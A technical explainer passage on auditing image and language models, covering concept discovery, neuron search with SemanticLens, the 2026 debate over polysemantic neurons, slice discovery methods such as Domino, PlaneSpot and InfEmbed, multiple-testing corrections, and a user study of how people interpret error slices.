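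Their concepts are patterns across many neurons. The program records the activations of one layer for many images of a class in a matrix *A*, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ

Each column of *V* is a concept, and each row of *U* says how strongly one image shows each concept. Fel and colleagues recommend doing this in the layer just before the output, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. If *w* holds the weights for the class and *b* is a constant, the score for an image is

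*y* ≈ Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *w*) + *b*

The importance of concept *i* for that image is its term in the sum, *u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *w*). These terms explain the score computed from the approximated activations, which can differ considerably from the real ones. For a ResNet-50 network, the relative error of the approximation was 0.57. Principal component analysis gives the smallest possible error for a given number of concepts, but its error was still 0.54, and its concepts changed much more from one sample of images to another.

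On the map, which Fel and colleagues call a strategic cluster graph, images lie close together if the same concepts were important for them. The colour of each point shows the image's most important concept. A concept's prevalence is how often it is the most important one, and its reliability is the model's accuracy on the images where it is.

For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. Much more rarely, the model relied mainly on piles of round yellow objects, and it was right on only 40% of those images. The map also helped to explain why the model mistook an orange for a lemon, because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for one, because of its wedge shape.

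A highly reliable strategy may still be a shortcut, such as relying on the source tag, because a shortcut also scores well on test data that has the same flaw as the training data.

### Searching a network's neurons by text

With PCX or the concept map, a person still has to work out what each neuron or concept responds to, usually by looking at the pictures that affect it most. A layer can have thousands of neurons. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated this step with the help of a second model:

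1. For each neuron, the program finds the images that activate it most strongly. On ImageNet, 30 images per neuron were enough.
2. It crops each image to the part that matters to the neuron.
3. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, turns each crop into an embedding. The researchers used Mobile-CLIP, a relative of CLIP.
4. The program averages the crops' embeddings to get one embedding for the neuron.

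A person can then search the neurons by typing a phrase. The program embeds the phrase and ranks the neurons by their cosine similarity to it, minus their similarity to an empty text. When Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 network for "person", one of the two closest neurons responded to hijabs and the other to dark skin. The dark-skin neuron contributed to the class "steel drum", which could make the classifier unfair. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text laid over a picture. Earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance.

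The program labels each neuron with the closest phrase from a list, or leaves it unlabelled if the empty text fits at least as well. More than a hundred neurons related to dogs, but none matched Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle. Dreyer and colleagues suggest adding training data for these breeds. A missing label is weak evidence that the network has not learned a breed, since the network may represent it across several neurons or Mobile-CLIP may not recognise it.

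With the same embeddings, the program can compare two models, even if they differ in design. For every neuron in model *M*, it finds the most similar neuron in model *N*, then averages these similarities. The result depends on the direction of the comparison. If *N* has learned everything *M* has and much more, the average is high from *M* to *N* but lower from *N* to *M*. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained for longer than the other. The less trained version used one mop-like feature to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat, while the other version had a separate feature for the dog.

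### An audit of the class "ox"

A person can also use SemanticLens to check a class against their expectations, by writing one list of features that should matter and another of features that should not. For "ox", Dreyer and colleagues put curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body on the first list. The second list included palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, which they had found by looking at neurons that matched none of their labels.

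The program scores each neuron by its best match on either list and uses relevance to measure how much the neuron contributes to "ox" decisions. Neurons that contribute a lot and match the second list are leads. If a neuron contributes a lot and matches neither list, a person should look at its examples.

The network used neurons for curved horns and short, rough fur, but also for palm trees, Indian people and carts. To find out how much the last three, unwanted features affected the output, the researchers generated pictures that contained them but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores on these pictures with its scores on real ox photographs.

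The AUC was above 0.98 for pictures with one unwanted feature, so a real ox nearly always scored higher than they did. For pictures of a person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five of 1,000 classes for more than half of them. Anyone who tested each feature separately would have concluded that none mattered much.

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with expected features for 26 other ImageNet classes. In every class, some relevant neurons responded to something other than the listed valid features, such as snow for "shovel" or children for "screwdriver". This is a strict standard, because a single relevant background neuron is enough for a class to fail. The result also depends on which features the person thought to list.

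In the ox analysis, Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 in layer 3 as responding to long-furred animals on grass in one place and to Indian people in another. This may be a numbering error, or the neuron may respond to both.

### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. SemanticLens gives every neuron a single embedding, which suits a neuron with one meaning. Suppose 15 of a neuron's 30 examples show cats and 15 show cars, with identical embeddings within each group and a similarity of 0 between the groups. The average embedding then has a similarity of only 0.71 to each group's embeddings.

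SemanticLens includes two measures that can help detect this. Clarity is the average similarity between pairs of examples, which is 0.48 here and would be 1 if all the examples had the same embedding. To measure polysemanticity, the program splits the examples into two clusters, adds up the embeddings in each and subtracts the similarity of the two sums from 1. The cat-and-car neuron scores 1, the highest possible score for unrelated groups. Dreyer and colleagues found that VGG-16 has several polysemantic neurons, which made it harder to match the network to lists of expected features.

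How common such neurons are has been a larger question for language models. A much-cited 2023 experiment used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that only 5,203 of these explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so unrelated features have to share neurons. An auditor who knew one of a neuron's meanings would then know little about the others. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary.

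Nick Cammarata, who started the 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The share of whole neurons with one job is lower if the two poles do different things. If the poles were independent, each pole would have one main job in about 81% of neurons.

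Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an early image network, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects the V-shaped outline that both have.

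These estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% figure as a rough guide.

Comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023 is also misleading, because the models and the criteria both differ. A fairer comparison uses the same model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of 500 random neurons had one main meaning. Part of the rise may still come from the different criterion, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if no short explanation predicts most of its activations.

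### Tests of the new view

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports a return to neurons. It showed that neurons are as sparse a basis as the entries of sparse autoencoders for tracing how a language model computes an output. A basis is sparse if a few of its units account for most of the effect.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

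Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare use for tornadoes. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart from passages about Colorado. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

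*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons do to a language model's output. Each time a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running total of activations. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of a Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

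Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not neurons, so it does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. But the finding suggests that some neurons seem less coherent than they are because researchers have described them only by what makes them fire. For example, an existing automatic description of the "John" neuron, based on its inputs, does not mention John. SemanticLens also labels neurons by their inputs, so it could miss a shared effect in the same way.

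### How much has changed

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The V-shape neuron can be given one meaning, "V-shaped outline", but that label doesn't help an auditor tell whether the network has seen a cat or a car.

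Another objection is that explaining a single output means reading more neurons in a larger model, even if each is clearer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

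Reading them all might still not be enough. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because a neuron that looks harmless can serve a harmful purpose in combination with others. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that what a neuron appears to do also depends on the inputs researchers give it, but interpretability is most needed for behaviour that nobody expected. SemanticLens has the same limit, since it can describe a neuron only by images in the auditor's dataset.

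An incomplete reading may be good enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

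## Finding groups of examples where a model fails

SpRAy, PCX and the concept maps group decisions by how a model reaches them, and a person then has to work out whether a group matters. Slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes instead. It searches labelled data for slices where the model does worse than elsewhere. A slice is a subset whose members share a property a person could name.

### What a slice discovery method must return

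Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the task a formal definition. The method receives a trained classifier *h* and a set of labelled examples. Let *S* be 1 for members of a slice and 0 for all other examples, and let ℓ be a measure of performance such as accuracy. The model underperforms on the slice if

E[ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 1] < E[ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 0] − *ε*

The left side is the expected performance on inputs *X* with labels *Y* inside the slice. The right side is the expected performance on everything else, minus a margin *ε*, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set to 10 percentage points of accuracy. The method returns a list of subsets. It succeeds if, for every slice where the model underperforms, there is at least one subset in which the share of examples that belong to the slice is above a chosen threshold.

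The slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person would recognise. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because a program could return the set of all errors, where accuracy is 0%.

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 10,000 images, so it makes 500 errors, but is only 60% accurate on a slice of 200 of these images. The slice contains 80 errors, which is 16% of the errors in 2% of the images. Accuracy on the other 9,800 images is 95.7%, so the slice lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, although the model does more than 35 points worse on it. A person who looked at 20 errors chosen at random would see about three from the slice.

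### Combining the columns of a table

For tabular data, coherence is easy to guarantee. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that defines each slice by values in the table's columns, such as "country = Germany and gender = male", so the definition also describes what the examples have in common.

Finding groups where a model fails is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of conditions. A table with 15 columns and ten possible values in each has 150 slices with one condition, 10,500 with two and 455,000 with three. With any number of conditions, there are about four quadrillion.

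Slice Finder begins with the slices that have one condition. It compares the model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability, inside and outside each slice. The effect size *φ* expresses the gap relative to how much the loss varies between examples:

*φ* = √2 · (*L*ₛ − *L*ᵣ) / √(*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ᵣ²)

Here *L* is the average loss and *σ*² its variance, for the slice (*s*) and the rest of the data (*r*). If *φ* reaches the user's threshold, Slice Finder uses Welch's t-test to check whether chance could explain the gap. It reports a slice that passes both tests and does not search its subsets. It adds a second condition only to slices that failed, then a third, and so on.

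Setting a minimum size removes many more candidates, because every subset of a slice that is too small is also too small. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses such a minimum to prune its search. Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data step by step to isolate the errors. A tree can be faster, but its groups never overlap, so it can miss one of two overlapping slices.

Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest slice it reported contained 14,065 married people out of about 30,000, with an effect size of 0.58. The next two slices were husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406), who together are nearly the same people, selected by a different column. One of the decision tree's slices was defined by four conditions and contained seven people. In a second dataset, on credit card fraud,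 many columns had anonymous names such as V14, so even a slice with a simple definition could be hard to understand.

To measure accuracy, Chung and colleagues chose slices at random and flipped each label in them with 50% probability. The step-by-step search recovered the affected examples more accurately than the decision tree, and both did much better than clustering similar rows.

### Domino's mixture of images, labels and predictions

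Photographs do not come with columns for "taken at night" or "vintage car". Domino, the method from Eyuboglu and colleagues' paper, replaces the columns with an embedding. It has three steps:

1. CLIP or a similar model turns each image *i* into an embedding *zᵢ*. If the embedding is long, the program first compresses it to 128 numbers.
2. The program fits a mixture model to the embeddings, the true labels *yᵢ* and the predictions *ŷᵢ* together. It returns the groups where the predictions differ most from the labels.
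3. For each group, the program searches a list of phrases for the one that fits best.

The mixture resembles the one that PCX fits to relevance vectors, but with two extra factors. The program chooses the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*Sⱼ*) · P(*zᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) · P(*yᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ · P(*ŷᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ

P(*Sⱼ*) is the share of examples in group *j*. The next factor is a normal distribution, which is high if image *i* lies near the group's centre. The last two factors are high if the image's label and prediction are common in the group. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating which group each image belongs to and updating the groups.

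The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions matter compared with the embedding. Suppose the model predicts "car" for 90% of the images in one group and for 10% in another. If an image's prediction is "car", that multiplies the odds that it belongs to the first group rather than the second by 9 if γ is 1, and by about 3.5 billion if γ is 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used. The embedding can offset even the larger factor, because in 128 dimensions, being 0.6 standard deviations further from a group's centre along every dimension lowers that group's odds by about as much. Raising γ makes the groups purer in their errors but the images in them less alike.

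The mixture takes labels and predictions as separate inputs, so it can separate missed cars from other objects mistaken for cars. A single loss value may not distinguish these errors. The program also starts each group with images from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts every combination of true and predicted class. It fits 25 groups by default.

To describe a group, the program averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the program might describe a group of unusual cars as "a photo of a car". For ImageNet, the list contained "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For medical data, it contained text from physicians' reports.

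*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues) demonstrates the method on a network that detects cars. The network made 155 errors on 50,000 images, with no obvious pattern. Domino found groups of car interiors, off-road cars, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. It also returned a group whose images seemed to have nothing in common.

### How often Domino finds a planted slice

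A few good examples do not show how many slices a method misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 1,235 trained models with known weak slices, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the slices in three ways:

- **Rare slices:** one kind of example makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlation slices:** a feature often accompanies the label, so the model learns to use it as a shortcut. For instance, a necktie detector trained on photographs where people with ties mostly wore glasses was right about only half of the people who wore glasses but no tie.
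- **Noisy-label slices:** one kind of example has more wrong labels than the rest.

Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of settings, and no earlier method did so in more than 23%. On photographs, Domino's first choice was the name of the slice or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice. The name or a synonym was among its first ten choices in about half of settings.

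For correlation slices in photographs, the much simpler method of dividing the images by the cells of the confusion matrix did better than Domino's mixture. This makes sense for a strong shortcut, since most people the necktie detector wrongly labels as wearing a tie will be wearing glasses. An auditor looking for shortcuts should look through the false positives and false negatives separately before trying anything more elaborate.

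Most of these comparisons measure success by precision-at-10, the share of true slice members among the ten images that the method ranks highest in its group. A method scores well if those ten images are a clear sample of the slice, even if it misses most of the slice's members.

### Using the audited model's own view

CLIP may group images by features that the audited model ignores. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the model's own activations from the layer before the output. For the images of one class, PlaneSpot compresses these activations to two numbers per image. It adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight, and fits a mixture of normal distributions to the three numbers.

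PlaneSpot ranks its groups by error rate times number of errors, which favours groups that are both large and inaccurate. The slice of 200 images with 80 errors would score 0.4 × 80 = 32. A group of ten images with 10 errors would score only 10, and a group of 2,000 with 100 errors would score 5.

Plumb and colleagues tested it on SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images where the task is to detect whether a square is present. They mislabeled the training images in one to three slices, so the trained network failed almost completely on those slices and was 99% accurate elsewhere. Because the network had no other weak slices, they could count false discoveries. They counted a slice as found if a method's groups covered at least 80% of it, including only groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that slice.

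They also planted slices such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The comparison included Spotlight, which searches the model's activations for regions with high loss, and Barlow, which fits a decision tree to features from a separately trained network.

| Method | Slices found, artificial images | False discoveries, artificial images | Slices found, photographs |
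|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All the methods did worse on photographs, despite the easier thresholds. They also did worse when a model had several weak slices, often because they merged two slices into one group. Slices that needed more features to define were generally harder to find.

### Errors with the same cause

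Two images can look alike and still be wrong for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore define a coherent slice as one whose errors have the same origin in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, relies on influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example *z* would change if the developers removed a training example *z*′ and retrained the model:

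*I*(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. InfEmbed represents each test example by a short embedding, usually of 100 numbers, instead of a very long list of the influence of every training example. The dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence. K-means, a standard algorithm, then clusters the test examples by their embeddings.

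The reason this separates kinds of errors is easiest to see for a model's last layer, ignoring *H*. There the similarity of two examples is

(*y* − *p*)ᵀ(*y*′ − *p*′) · *x*ᵀ*x*′

where *y* marks the true class with a 1, *p* holds the predicted probabilities and *x* holds the activations that feed the last layer. With two classes, suppose a model gives the true class a probability of only 0.1. If the true class is the first, *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9). Another error of the same kind has the same vector, so the first factor is 1.62. For the opposite error it is −1.62, and for a correct answer with a probability of 0.9 it is only 0.18. InfEmbed thus groups errors of the same kind without a setting like γ.

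InfEmbed also lists a slice's "opponents", the training examples that most increase its loss. In one ImageNet slice, the network misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The opponents all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. An embedding based on subject matter would be unlikely to group these images. However, InfEmbed requires the training data and the model's gradients, whereas Domino needs only the model's outputs.

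### Density among neighbours

Most of these methods get coherence indirectly, from clustering. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) measure and maximise it directly in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. They assume that images occupy a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of possible embeddings, so straight-line distances between far-apart images can mislead. Their program approximates the surface with a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours, as SpRAy does with heatmaps.

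A slice's manifold compactness is the number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, averaged over all members. For a slice of four images, it is 3 if every image has the other three among its nearest neighbours, and 0 if no image has any of the others.

The program gives every image a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ *wᵢ lᵢ* + *λ* Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ*

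Here *lᵢ* is the loss on image *i*, and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if image *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of *i* and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours errors, the second images that are close together, and *λ* balances the two. The weights can add up to at most a chosen share of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the user removes the first one and runs the program again.

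The formula needs only a loss, so the method also works for models that are not classifiers. For a network that detects pedestrians in driving scenes, it found a slice of pictures taken at night with an average precision of 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. For a classifier of blond hair, it found a slice of blond men with an accuracy of 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for all blond people.

### Which method is best

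Both of the newer methods did better than Domino on its own benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10 for trained models on photographs.

| Comparison by | Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Domino | 45% | 40% | 60% |
| | InfEmbed | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| Yu and colleagues | Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| | Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
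| | PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| | Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Domino's scores differ between the two comparisons by up to 12.5 points, so the table does not show whether InfEmbed or manifold compactness is better. InfEmbed also beat Domino on X-rays and on two of the three kinds of slice in brain recordings. On SpotCheck, Wang and colleagues found 91% of the slices with InfEmbed and 85% with PlaneSpot, but 15% of InfEmbed's groups were false discoveries, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

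PlaneSpot came first in its designers' tests and last in those by Yu and colleagues. The choice of embedding may partly explain the difference. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that, on photographs, CLIP embeddings gave a precision nearly 15 points higher than the audited model's own activations, though the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A model that relies on a feature such as glasses has to represent it, but may have no distinct representation of a rare kind of object that it has hardly seen. SpotCheck's artificial shapes, however, are unlike the photographs that CLIP learned from.

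The best method therefore depends on the kind of slice, which an auditor does not know in advance. The best values for settings such as γ also depend on it. Researchers can tune these settings on planted slices, but Plumb and colleagues note that developers of a real model have no known slices to tune them on.

More recent work tries to tie the descriptions more closely to the model or the task. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that a phrase from CLIP describes the images and may be unrelated to why the audited model failed. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The program finds the concepts whose values most affect the wrong answers, clusters the errors by them and names the concepts that define each cluster. This explains the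 cause more directly, but works only for concept bottleneck models. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) can audit any medical image classifier and uses reports and patient metadata as well as the images.

### Slices that are bad by chance

A small group can look weak although nothing is wrong with it. Suppose a model's true accuracy on some kind of image is 95%, the same as everywhere else, and the test set has 20 such images. The probability of three or more errors, which means a measured accuracy of 85% or less, is

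1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 · 0.05 · 0.95¹⁹ − 190 · 0.05² · 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.075

A program that checks a hundred groups of this size will report seven or eight false alarms on average. With 200 images per group, the same result would occur less than once in ten million groups, which is one reason to prefer large groups. As an initial sanity check, *FreaAI* (2021), a tool for tabular data, uses a test that takes group size into account, so a larger group can rank as stronger evidence than a smaller one with slightly lower accuracy.

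The smallest slices are also the most numerous, and their accuracy can depend on only a few examples. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates slicing with 16 loan applicants. The worst slice it lists is men aged 30 to 50, with an accuracy of 50%, but that slice has four people, so the figure comes from two errors.

If a program runs *m* independent tests, each with a probability *α* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *α*)ᵐ. At the usual *α* of 5%, this is 34% for eight tests and 99.4% for a hundred. Real slices overlap, so their tests are not independent, but the risk still grows with the number of slices tested. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives this as a reason to generate specific hypotheses about where a model will fail instead of testing every slice.

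The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides *α* by the number of tests. For a hundred groups of 20 images, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, and a group needs six errors to pass instead of four. This removes nearly all false alarms, but also many real slices:

| True accuracy of the slice | Chance of detection without correction | Chance of detection with correction |
|---|---|---|
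| 95% (no problem) | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 85% | 35% | 7% |
| 60% | 98% | 87% |

Another approach accepts some false alarms but limits their share of the findings. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) shows why this share matters with the example of an analyst who tests 100 possible patterns, ten of them real. If the analyst detects 80% of the real patterns, the usual significance threshold gives about 13 findings, of which about five are false.

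The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share but needs the results of all the tests at once. Slice Finder uses α-investing, which works while the search is still running. The program starts with a permitted amount of error, uses up some on each test and regains some with each discovery. It tests the largest slices first, since these are the most likely to pass. In Chung and colleagues' census experiment, α-investing was slightly more accurate than the other two corrections.

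The auditor can also have the program search one part of the data, then measure accuracy on a held-out part. If each of the seven or eight false alarms gets 20 new images, on average about 0.6 of them will again show an accuracy of 85% or less. A slice with a true accuracy of 60% would almost always score that low again. But the split leaves fewer examples for the search, and a slice with a true accuracy of 85% would be flagged in both rounds only about 35% of the time.

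The protection weakens if the auditor keeps revising hypotheses and testing them on the same held-out data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives a bound for this case. If an analyst tests at most *s* hypotheses, stops after *k* have passed, and each test has a false-alarm probability of at most *p*, the probability of any false discovery is at most *sᵏp*. With 100 hypotheses and a stop after two passes, *p* must be at most one in a million to keep this bound no higher than 1%.

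Methods such as Domino have a further problem because they group images using the labels and the model's predictions as well as the images themselves. If a group consists mostly of missed cars, the method will add missed cars from new data to it too, so its accuracy will be low again even if the images have nothing in common. As Plumb and colleagues describe, if a model is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people, a method could return only the 10% it got wrong, and an auditor might conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. To check a group properly, the auditor has to count every image that fits its description, including those the model got right.

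### Shortcuts that cause no errors

Statistical corrections cannot help with failures that are missing from the data. In the hypothetical hospital, slice discovery should easily find the 20 scans where the mark and the diagnosis disagree. But if the test set contains no such scans, the classifier that reads the mark is 100% accurate, so there are no errors to group.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data must already include the kind of error an auditor is looking for. In one experiment, they added a tag, a stripe or blur to all training X-rays of one age group but left the test images unchanged. The network then failed on that age group, InfEmbed found the errors, and about 80% of the opponents were training images with the added signal. If the test images of that age group had also carried the signal, the network could have kept using it without making those errors.

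Sometimes a shortcut is present in only part of a class, like the source tag on some of the horse photographs. An error-based method might return a group of untagged horses that the Fisher vector classifier failed to recognize. A person would see ordinary pictures of horses and have to notice that something was missing. In SpRAy's clusters, the heatmaps highlighted the tag itself.

SpRAy and similar tools can also separate two strategies that are equally accurate. If a classifier recognises some horses by their shape and others by the tag, and is right 95% of the time in both cases, the gap in the formal definition is zero and there is no slice to discover, even though the explanations differ.

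Clustering explanations has the opposite weakness, since it does not favour groups with many errors. InfEmbed found a slice of 139 news articles on which the model was only 3% accurate. Most had the label "science and technology", but the model classified them as "business". They included reports on Intel's profits and a Google product launch, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong. If the model relied on the same words as it does for other business news, clustering its explanations would probably not separate these articles from the rest.

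## What people conclude from the groups they are shown

Slice discovery produces a set of examples, but an engineer has to describe what the examples have in common before acting on them. If a slice of dash-cam photos seems to show stop signs in snow, a carmaker may collect more winter photos or delay a launch in snowy regions. Both would be unnecessary if the model detects stop signs in snow as well as it detects other stop signs. Benchmarks with planted slices do not measure this risk, because they leave out the person who interprets the slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how people interpret slices in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023).

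### 180 hypotheses about one model

Johnson and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups of photos from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four made up of randomly chosen errors. That made 60 groups, 40 of them from the two tools. Every photo in a group contained the object, so an error meant the network had missed it.

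The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the participant looked at 20 photos with the errors outlined in red, wrote a hypothesis about the kind of photo the network does badly on, and marked which of the 20 fitted it. Three people described each group, giving 180 hypotheses in total.

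To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search the test set for photos of the same object that might fit the description, and confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the matches was more than 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photos of the object. They found enough matches to check 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses | Correct hypotheses, stricter check |
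|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% |

The stricter check compares the matches with all photos of the object instead of typical ones. The network found four of the five objects more often in typical photos. For example, it found the broccoli in 88% of typical photos but only 58% of all photos. The choice of comparison therefore changes how many hypotheses pass, but not how the methods rank.

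Domino's lead over random errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other differences in the main check could be. Some of the researchers had designed PlaneSpot, so bias towards their own tool does not explain why Domino did better. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

Participants found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. However, the number of photos that fitted a hypothesis did not predict whether it was correct. Overall, 61% of the hypotheses based on these slices were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos.

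People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. In a pilot study, where participants could write freely, many joined two groups with "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. The main study allowed only one group per description, so some disagreement may come from people choosing different parts of a mixed slice. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use such disagreement to collect several candidate explanations for one slice.

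### Why a description that fits can be wrong

The number of photos that fit a description shows how common a feature is within the slice. A hypothesis about the model concerns how common errors are among all photos with that feature. If the slice is a sample of errors, Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(error | feature) = P(feature | error) · P(error) / P(feature)

Suppose a network misses the giraffe in 200 of 1,000 photos, and 120 of those 200 also show people. If 600 of the 1,000 photos show people, the error rate for photos with people is 120/600, or 20%, the same as for all photos. If only 240 show people, that rate is 50%. Someone who saw only the 200 errors couldn't tell which case was true. Participants in the study also saw 40 random photos of each object, which gave them a rough idea of how common a feature was.

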